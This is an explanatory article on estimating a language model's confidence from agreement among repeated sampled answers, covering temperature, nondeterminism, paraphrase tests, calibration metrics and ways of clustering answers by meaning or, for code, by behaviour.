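# Using agreement among repeated AI answers as a measure of confidence before deployment

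## What it means to read confidence from repeated answers

Developers can estimate how far to trust a large language model's answer by measuring agreement among repeated answers. They ask the model the same question several times, either in the same words or in paraphrases, and group the answers, called samples, into clusters with the same meaning. The agreement rate is the share of samples in the largest cluster. If nine of ten samples name Paris as the capital of France and one names Rome, the rate is 0.9. Developers use this rate as a stand-in for the chance that the answer is right. Computing it requires repeated queries, but no answer key or access to the inside of the model.

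### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over possible answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". Ten answers from such a model would include "Rome" about four times. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at temperature zero the software takes the most probable token at every step.

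Runs can differ even at temperature zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran AI agents (models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases) five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and outcomes still changed from run to run. They point to three causes. The result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which a computer adds the terms, servers process requests in batches of varying size, and processors schedule the same work differently each time. A repeated answer at temperature zero also reveals little about confidence, because it hides alternatives such as Rome, which had probability 0.4 in the earlier example.

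### Why agreement counts as evidence

The case for trusting steady answers rests on the assumption that right answers coincide and wrong ones scatter. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a word problem that asks for the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Taking the most probable token at each step, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 40. Two of its sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different arithmetic: one subtracted both end stretches from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. A mistake can happen anywhere in a calculation, and different mistakes usually lead to different numbers. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*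 (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) names the assumption and develops statistical tests for it. The assumption commonly held, though to varying degrees, on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database queries.

Agreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. If wrong answers fall evenly and independently over the options, two wrong guesses at a birthday match about once in 364 times, so a match is strong evidence of something better than guessing, whereas two wrong answers to a four-option multiple-choice question match one time in three. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that with four options, the agreement rate has a floor near 1/4 even when a model answers at random.

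A vote works if the right answer forms the largest cluster, but reading the cluster's size as confidence requires large clusters to be right more often than small ones across many questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that majority voting can recover the right answer from a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer gets about 30 votes in a hundred and each wrong answer about seven. But the agreement rate is only 0.3, so a rule that withholds everything below 0.8 would withhold this correct answer.

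A model's wrong answers sometimes vary between samples and sometimes repeat. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Comparing the samples would have revealed the problem. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, so at least one of those wrong answers must have come up five or more times. Agreement cannot expose a self-consistent error, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all or nearly all samples.

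Agreement can also underestimate a model's accuracy when a question has several right answers, because correct samples can differ from each other. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) illustrates this with a confidence estimate that drops from 0.9 to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy.

Drawing more samples does not fix either problem. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes majority voting as a Monte Carlo estimator, a method that approximates a distribution by random draws. Here, that is the model's own distribution over answers. A hundred samples estimate it more accurately than ten do, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select that wrong answer.

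### Where the idea came from

Wang and colleagues at Google Research introduced self-consistency in 2022, mainly to raise accuracy. They sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. This raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. In a section of additional studies, they also found that the share of samples that gave the most common answer tracked accuracy closely, and they suggested using a low share as a sign of low confidence. Their procedure required answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Kuhn and colleagues relaxed that restriction in 2023 by clustering answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. They then computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over the clusters.

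There are two main alternatives to repeated sampling. One is to combine the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This requires no extra generation, but Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that many commercial interfaces do not expose those probabilities. The other is to ask the model how sure it is, either as a percentage or by having it judge its own answer true or false. Xiao and colleagues cite conflicting findings on whether the replies are well calibrated or overconfident.

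### Consistency, confidence, calibration and correctness

Researchers use "consistency" loosely. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) lists factual alignment, logical soundness and agreement within diverse outputs among its meanings. In repeated sampling, it means how closely the samples match, which one can measure without knowing the right answers.

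Confidence is a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. It may be the agreement rate, or come from token probabilities or the model's own statement, and these can differ widely for the same answer. Whether the answer is correct can be determined only by checking it against an answer key or the world. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers. If confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes consistency, which is whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, from calibration, which is whether the system is correct when it is confident.

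Consider again the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Suppose a model answers "2" in nine of ten samples and, when asked, gives itself a 60% chance of being right. Its consistency is high and its stated confidence is moderate, but its answer is wrong. Nobody can tell from one question whether either number is calibrated.

Checking whether agreement rates match accuracy requires a batch of questions. Ding reports results for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level four-option questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52% of the time. If the agreement rate were the probability of being right, that figure would have been 80% or more. Relabelling all those answers "52% confident" would fix the calibration on this set but would not show which ones were wrong.

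### Two jobs before deployment

People who speak of checking agreement "before deployment" may mean either of two jobs.

One use of repeated answers is to test whether a whole system behaves steadily enough to release. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, grade every run as a success or a failure, and compute an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.64 if nine in ten do, and 0 if half do. It also scores 1 if every run fails, because they designed the measure to be independent of accuracy, so a release test needs an accuracy figure as well. Across 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they found only modest outcome consistency on a general-assistant benchmark and a customer-service simulation. They suggest that an organization could set a minimum score for moving an agent from a sandboxed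 pilot into production, but warn that a good score is not sufficient.

The other job is to validate a rule that will later judge answers one at a time. Bouchard and Chauhan describe the usual form, in which each response gets a score between 0 and 1 and is flagged if the score falls below a threshold. The system can then withhold the flagged answer or escalate it to a person or a larger model. The rule is useful in service because there is no answer key, but testing it before release requires one. Evaluators collect questions typical of the intended use, grade the model's answers, and check which answers would have passed a given threshold. Kuhn and colleagues likewise advise extensive evaluation in the specific deployment context.

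Agreement among repeated answers can be used to test whether a model is consistent overall or to decide which of its answers to trust, and the same model can do well on one use and badly on the other. A model that gives varying answers to a fifth of its questions may fail the consistency test, but agreement can still be a very good guide to which answers to trust if most of the model's errors are in that fifth. If a model repeats the same answer every time it is asked a question, whether right or wrong, it passes the consistency test, but agreement can't be used to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

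### How to score a confidence score

Five measures recur in this literature. A made-up set of five graded answers is enough to compute them all.

| Question | Agreement rate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | right |
| B | 0.9 | wrong |
| C | 0.8 | right |
| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.4 | wrong |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, so if the right answer scores higher in four pairs and lower in the other two, the AUROC is 0.67. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there are no pairs and the AUROC is undefined. Ties are common with agreement scores because a few samples can produce only a few values. In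 *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), for example, three comparison answers allow only four levels. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula gives tied pairs no credit, so a score that was identical for every answer would get an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between score and accuracy. It is computed by sorting the answers into bins by score, taking the difference between the mean score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averaging the differences, weighted by bin size. With one bin for scores of 0.8 and above and another for the rest, the upper bin has a mean score of 0.9 and two-thirds of its answers are right, while the lower bin has a mean score of 0.5 and half of its answers are right. The ECE is then 0.14. With a separate bin for each answer, the same data give an ECE of 0.38. Lyu and colleagues prefer the Brier score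 because ECE depends on how the answers are binned.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the answers in the table, it is (0 + 0.81 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.234, and most of that comes from the confident mistake on question B. Giving every answer a score of 0.6, the share that were right, would result in a Brier score of 0.24. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but their AUROC would be 0.5 because they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

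Once a threshold is set, coverage is the share of questions whose answers the rule accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers. With a threshold of 0.8, coverage is 60% and selective risk is one in three, compared with an error rate of 40% when all five answers are accepted. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the risk to zero, but the rule loses most of its usefulness because coverage falls to 20%. The better threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how valuable a person's time is.

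A good value on any of these measures does not mean that acting on the score produces more right answers. In a small test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Sethi scored answers by whether they persisted when the prompt was reworded, and replaced those that did not with a new sample. The score reached an AUROC of 0.990, but every task ended as it had with a single answer, and the method used 4.32 times as many model calls. Withholding answers cannot add right ones either. In the table, accepting everything lets through three right answers, while the 0.8 threshold lets through two.

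## How the answers to be compared are produced

Before clustering the answers, a developer has to decide how many samples to draw, at what temperature, what else the model's context may contain, and what to change between prompts. All four decisions affect the agreement rate, so the same model can score 0.9 on a question under one set of choices and 0.5 under another.

### Temperature

Token probabilities start out as raw scores, written z. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

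pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent choosing its next step. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The probability of looking up the order is 0.64 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. Sampling the choice many times at each temperature would give agreement rates close to these probabilities, even though the model's scores stay the same. An agreement threshold tested at one temperature therefore needs to be tested again if the temperature changes.

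The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token (greedy decoding). Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both tend to raise agreement by removing rare answers. Keeping the top two options in the example would raise the 0.64 to 0.76.

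### Fresh contexts

If a developer asks a question twice in the same chat, the first answer becomes part of the input to the second, so the two no longer count as separate evidence. A memory feature can cause the same problem across chats. Document retrieval can also change the input by fetching different passages each time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that such calls are not really repeats, and suggest freezing the whole context, including retrieved text, memory and the list of tools. In practice, this means starting a new conversation for every sample, with memory off and the same instructions and documents.

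Caching or reusing a random seed can make answers agree without indicating confidence. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) avoided commercial models partly because those services may store and reuse outputs. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, so ten runs with the same seed may only repeat one sample.

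### Why answers differ at temperature zero

The order of additions matters because computers round after each one. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. The software changes the order of additions with the number of requests in a batch, so the scores for one person's prompt can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab argues that computing token scores normally involves no step that depends on the order in which parallel processors finish their work. It therefore rejects the common explanation that variation in this order changes the scores, which Rabanser and colleagues list as one of three causes.

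*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding differences matter when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change can then reverse their ranking, and all the text after that token may differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches reproduced the original text, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the output diverged at the 58th token. A test of one prompt can't show how often this happens. In a larger test, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* counted 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, though many of them may have meant the same thing. After Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations independent of batch size, there was only one distinct completion.

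Sometimes the change reaches the answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied more for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Calculating with 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation. Two different answers at temperature zero suggest that two candidate words were nearly tied at some point in the text, perhaps at an unimportant word early on.

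### Repeating, paraphrasing and reordering

Repeating an identical prompt at a temperature above zero measures sampling noise. It shows how the model's probability is spread over the possible answers to that prompt, but not whether a different wording would change the answers.

Paraphrasing a prompt tests how sensitive the answers are to its wording. A developer who draws one sample per paraphrase at temperature 0.7 can't tell whether a different answer came from the new wording or from chance. With several samples per paraphrase, the wording is responsible if answers agree within each wording but differ between wordings, and random sampling is responsible if they vary within every wording. Recording which prompt produced each answer before pooling them makes this comparison possible.

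Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question tests for position effects. Suppose a model always picks option B, whatever it contains. Ten repeats of the same prompt will give ten Bs and an agreement rate of 1.0. If the developer shuffles the options between repeats and compares the text of the chosen options instead of their letters, the agreement rate will fall. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. Open questions have no equivalent test. A related test removes the options. Pinhanez and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues that found low consistency between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions.

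A self-consistent error can pass all three tests. If a model has learned a wrong date for a battle, it may give that date on every repeat, for every wording of the question and wherever that date appears in the list.

### How often models repeat an answer

Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM Research Brazil measured plain repetition on two multiple-choice tests. One was MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge and has four options per question. The other was MedQA, from which they took 1,273 five-option questions based on the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model every question ten times at each of three temperatures, and called the model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. They count 26 models, 23 of them small (2 to 8 billion parameters) and three medium (50 to 80 billion). However, their tables list 18 different models, with 12 on one test, 14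 on the other, and eight of those on both.

Small models typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently, usually at the lowest temperature. On MMLU-Redux, they answered an average of 69% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. The three medium models reached 96% to 99% at 0.3, though Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training. The table shows the share of questions that four of the models answered consistently, followed by the share of those answers that were right.

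| Model and test | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 53%, 81% right | 25%, 93% right | 11%, 94% right |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Redux | 98%, 81% right | 96%, 82% right | 94%, 83% right |
| medllama3-v20, MedQA | 96%, 75% right | 89%, 76% right | 88%, 76% right |
| BioMistral-7B, MedQA | 75%, 34% right | 34%, 20% right | 35%, 20% right |

A higher temperature makes nine matching answers less likely, and the Llama-3-8B answers that still met this requirement were very accurate. But the consistent answers from BioMistral-7B, a medical model, were right only 20% of the time at the higher temperatures, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Llama-3.3-70B answered so consistently that temperature had little effect, and it was consistently wrong on 16% to 18% of the questions at every temperature tested.

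Pinhanez and colleagues call their standard "0.99-consistency", by analogy with a source that succeeds 99% of the time. The test is looser than this name implies, because a model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time will still produce at least nine matches in ten on 74% of attempts. The MMLU-Redux results are identical for an 8-billion-parameter and a 2-billion-parameter model at all three temperatures, which is probably a copying mistake.

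### Making and checking paraphrases

Developers can write paraphrases by hand or ask a language model for them. The safest paraphrases change only the instruction and leave the question as it was. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Calibration Is Not Enough* to avoid introducing ambiguity, using instructions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They acknowledge that more extensive rewordings with exactly the same meaning are difficult to construct. However, real users also reword the question itself, and this approach doesn't test the effect of that.

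Even these mild changes affected the answers. Xia and colleagues used ten wordings with greedy decoding and counted how many gave an answer equivalent to the default wording's. On four sets of short factual questions, the share was 88% for TriviaQA, 86% for SciQ, 70% for Natural Questions and 64% for PopQA. Those figures include the default wording, which always matches itself. Of the nine alternatives, about 14% changed the answer on TriviaQA and 40% on PopQA. Rounding effects at temperature zero may account for some of these changes.

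Rewording the question is riskier, because a small change can alter its meaning. Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, but "What is the tallest mountain on Earth?" can reasonably be answered with Mauna Kea, which is taller from base to summit. If a model answers Everest in five samples with "highest" and Mauna Kea in five with "tallest", the agreement rate is 0.5, and a rule with a threshold of 0.8 withholds a correct answer. A leading paraphrase can instead raise agreement on a wrong answer. If the question becomes "Why is K2 the highest mountain on Earth?", every sample may accept the false premise.

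A good way to check that two wordings ask the same question is to look for an answer that would be right for one and wrong for the other. Numbers, dates, units, negations and words such as "current" or "all" need the closest reading. A second model can do the first check, with a person reviewing a sample of its decisions. It also helps to try the paraphrases on questions with known answers. If one wording keeps producing different answers from the rest, the developer should reread it before concluding that the model is unsure.

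### Whether confidence scores survive a change of wording

Xia and colleagues mainly studied how changes in wording affect confidence scores. They tested ten scoring methods on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of the four sets. The methods included token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and classifiers trained on its internal activity.

Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation of the score across the ten instruction wordings, leaving out any wording that changed the answer. The other two measures use ten samples drawn from a single prompt at temperature 0.7. Stability is one minus the average standard deviation of the score within the largest cluster. Sensitivity measures how much more the scores differ between the largest and smallest clusters than within the largest.

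Averaged over models, robustness ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and stability from 0.89 to 1.00, but sensitivity never exceeded 0.28. Stated confidence on SciQ is typical, with a robustness of 0.99, a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.03, so it hardly changed when either the wording or the answer changed. The usual measures can easily miss this. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same score, based only on how hard the question was. That score had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration, but a sensitivity of zero.

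One example question asks what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters sometimes answered "Concave", sometimes "Concave lens" and sometimes, wrongly, "Convex". A classifier applied to the end of the answer gave "Concave" a score of 1.00 and "Concave lens" 0.07, which clearly fails on stability because the two answers mean the same thing. The model's stated confidence was 1.00 for the wrong answer and 0 for both right ones, yet it received a perfect 1.00 for sensitivity because that measure ignores which answer gets the higher score.

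Xia and colleagues left out agreement-based scores because those already need several samples to produce one number. They note that such scores can be insensitive too, since two different answers that each appear in half the samples get the same score. A developer can run a version of the robustness test on agreement by computing the agreement rate separately for each wording. Ten wordings with ten samples each require 100 calls per question.

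### How many samples to draw

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model would give an answer in the long run. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how rough. For n samples with agreement rate p, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

| Samples | 70% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40–0.89 | 0.72–1.00 |
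| 20 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.84–1.00 |
| 40 | 0.55–0.82 | 0.91–1.00 |
| 100 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.96–1.00 |

When seven of ten samples agree, the developer can't be sure that the model would give that answer even half the time. If all n samples agree, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for that rate is n/(n + 3.84), so it takes 35 unanimous samples to raise the limit above 0.9.

These intervals assume that the samples are independent, that they come from one fixed prompt, and that the answer was chosen before counting. In practice the developer picks the largest cluster after counting, so small samples tend to overstate that answer's long-run rate. If a model guesses at random among four options, each option has a long-run rate of 0.25, but the largest cluster in ten samples always has at least three members and has four or more 79% of the time.

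The interval estimates how often the model would give an answer in the long run, which doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If a model always miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK as two, the interval for that answer's long-run rate runs from 0.72 to 1.00 after ten samples and lies entirely above 0.99 after a thousand.

Each sample requires a model call, and Pinhanez and colleagues consider repeated calls often too expensive for practical use. Testing one model on their MedQA questions took 38,190 answers, ten per question at each of three temperatures. Stopping early saves some calls, mostly on questions the model answers inconsistently. Under their nine-in-ten rule, three different answers are enough to rule out consistency, but confirming it takes at least nine calls. Combining the designs multiplies the number of calls. Five paraphrases in four option orders, with ten samples of each, require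 200 calls for a single question. A developer might run all 200 for each question in a validation batch, find which kind of variation changes the answers most, and use only that kind once the system is in service.

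## How answers are grouped by meaning

After collecting the samples, the developer has to decide which ones count as the same answer. Counting two wordings of one answer separately lowers the agreement rate, while grouping different answers together raises it.

### Exact matching

Answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters can be grouped just by comparing strings. The software first normalises each answer, removing differences that don't affect the meaning. It extracts the final answer from the surrounding text, converts it to lower case, drops stray punctuation and writes "1,000" and "1000.0" the same way. It then puts identical strings in the same cluster. Normalising can wrongly make different answers match. Deleting all punctuation turns 2.5 into 25, and deleting units makes 5 mg match 5 g.

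Free-text answers are harder to group. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia and gets the following answers, which are invented for illustration.

| No. | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney |
| 2 | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| 3 | It's Sydney. |
| 4 | Canberra |
| 5 | Sydney, which is also the country's largest city. |
| 6 | Australia's capital is Sydney. |
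| 7 | Melbourne |
| 8 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| 9 | sydney. |
| 10 | The answer is Sydney. |

A person would sort these answers into seven for Sydney, two for Canberra and one for Melbourne, which gives Sydney, a wrong answer, an agreement rate of 0.7. Exact matching after normalisation groups only answers 1 and 9 together, so it produces nine clusters and an agreement rate of 0.2.

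Searching for a key phrase works better when the developer knows what to look for. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) graded short factual answers by checking whether the lower-cased reference answer appeared in the model's answer. This matched human judgement in more than 95% of the English cases they checked. A developer who is grouping answers has no reference answer to search for. They could search for names from a list of Australian cities, but this would still misread "not Sydney but Canberra".

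### Entailment in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true the other must be true as well. The procedure goes through the samples in order:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own and make it that cluster's representative.
2. Compare the next answer with the representative of the first cluster, checking entailment in both directions.
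3. If each entails the other, add the answer to that cluster.
4. If not, try the representative of the next cluster. If no cluster matches, open a new one with this answer as its representative.
5. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.

A classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI) compares two answers and returns "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which is much smaller than the models that generate the answers, and attached the question to each answer before comparing them. "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

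In the Australian example, answers 2 and 3 join answer 1, and answer 4 starts a new cluster for Canberra. Answer 5 entails "Sydney", but "Sydney" does not entail answer 5, because it doesn't include the claim that Sydney is the largest city. A strict check therefore puts answer 5 in its own cluster, and the final clusters contain six, two, one and one answers. The agreement rate falls to 0.6 because one sample included an extra true detail.

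Comparing every pair of ten answers would take 45 comparisons. Using representatives reduces this to 13 in the example, each with up to two runs of the classifier. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. If each of the 13 comparisons independently had a 92.7% chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake would be 63%. Many such mistakes would involve small clusters and leave the largest cluster unchanged.

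A general-purpose language model can replace the classifier. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entailed the second. They chose it for sentence-length answers because its decisions agreed well with human raters' decisions. They also told the answering models to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence", which makes the answers similar in length and form and therefore easier to group.

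*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares several grouping methods with clusters made by a person. It reports pairwise agreement of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for an NLI classifier, a language model judging entailment, and a method based on embeddings. None was clearly best on every measure.

### Embeddings and thresholds

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is

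cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The developer picks a threshold and treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity exceeds it. The embedding model runs once per answer, instead of once or twice per pair, and comparing the lists takes almost no time.

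*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by applying hierarchical clustering to their embeddings. Each answer starts in its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It measures closeness by average linkage, the mean similarity over all pairs with one answer in each cluster, and stops when the closest two clusters score below 0.95.

The choice of linkage can change which answers are grouped together. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.97, B and C 0.96, and A and C 0.90. A and B merge first. Average linkage then leaves C out because its average similarity to the pair is 0.93. Single linkage, which uses only the closest pair, would add C because of its similarity to B. It can therefore link answers in a chain whose ends have little in common.

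Abdaljalil and colleagues illustrate the method with six answers about the third planet from the sun, which should form clusters for Earth, Saturn and Mars. Their method found those three, while two-way entailment found five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but not the reverse, because the shorter answer doesn't mention Earth.

They also report better error detection than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.763 for Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the grouping, because they changed how the score is computed from the clusters too. They counted an answer as correct only if its embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to the reference answer's. Unusual wording can therefore make a correct answer count as wrong and also split the clusters, so wording may explain part of the match between the scores and the correctness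 labels. The speed advantage is easier to accept, though the reported 60-fold gain is for 200 samples per question, far more than most developers draw.

The same similarity threshold can mean different things in different embedding models. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried values from 0.70 to 0.95 and got their best results at the top of that range, while higher values made results worse. Datta and colleagues used 0.75 with a different, multilingual embedding model, after native speakers looked at the groupings. A developer who changes the embedding model has to choose the threshold again, preferably using pairs of answers that a person has marked as the same or different in meaning.

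A loose threshold can merge answers 2 and 8 in the Australian example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", because they differ by only one word. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, built 1,000 such pairs by taking a correct answer and changing only the key fact. A standard embedding model gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.91. A threshold of 0.85 would merge most pairs near that average. The table shows what could happen to the ten answers if single linkage then added both Canberra answers to the Sydney group.

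| Grouping rule | Clusters | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match after normalisation | 2 and eight single answers | 0.2 |
| Strict two-way entailment | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| A person's reading | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 |
| Loose embedding threshold, single linkage | 9, 1 | 0.9 |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the loose rule would let the wrong answer through, while the other three would withhold it.

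### How much the grouping rule matters

Hoche and colleagues argue that grouping is the main weakness of methods that compare samples. They paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that adds the year he published *The Origin of Species*. An NLI classifier gave these pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29. The test deliberately uses extreme differences in length, so it overstates how often ordinary samples would be split into separate groups.

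The remedy was an embedding model trained to recognise when two answers give the same fact. For the training data, a Llama model answered each of 3,160 questions ten times, and another model marked the answers right or wrong. Training made right answers to the same question more similar to each other and less similar to wrong ones. The trained model gave the Darwin-type pairs a similarity of 0.80 and the pairs with one changed fact 0.45. It also gave two wordings of "Madrid is the capital of France" a similarity of 0.98, so it had not simply learned to group correct answers. This matters because a repeated wrong answer should form one large cluster.

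Using this model for the grouping raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, and cut the time for comparing answers from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds per question. On the WebQuestions dataset, semantic entropy with the NLI classifier had scored 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. The threshold made a large difference even with the trained model. For a version of semantic entropy based on cluster sizes, AUROC rose from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold tried.

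*Anchor and Check* (2026) found no such benefit from moving beyond exact matching on short answers. Replacing normalised exact match with a small entailment classifier on TriviaQA and NQ-Open lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In an audit of 200 pairs that the classifier had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The two results are compatible because Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length or form of answers, so wording varied widely and a good test of meaning had many paraphrases to match. When answers are only a word or two long, a classifier has fewer paraphrases to match and can still merge answers that differ in meaning. A developer who can ask for a short answer in a fixed form may therefore gain more from doing so than from using a better classifier.

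### Grouping programs by what they do

Computer code has a more direct test of equivalence, which is to run it. Changing "<" to "<=" can make a correct program wrong while barely moving its embedding, and two programs with nothing in common on the page can give identical results. Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, a master's thesis at MIT, groups programs by their behaviour:

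1. Ask a model for many programs that solve the same task.
2. Ask a model for test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
4. Put programs with identical outputs on all the inputs in the same cluster.
5. Return a program from the largest cluster if that cluster's share of the programs reaches a threshold, and otherwise return nothing.

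The tests need no expected outputs because they only check whether two programs differ. If two programs give different outputs on a share δ of possible inputs, m independent random tests all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. For programs that differ on 5% of inputs, that is about 8% with 50 tests and 0.6% with 100. But tests written by a model are not independent random draws. If the model fails to handle empty lists when writing programs, it may also leave them out when writing tests.

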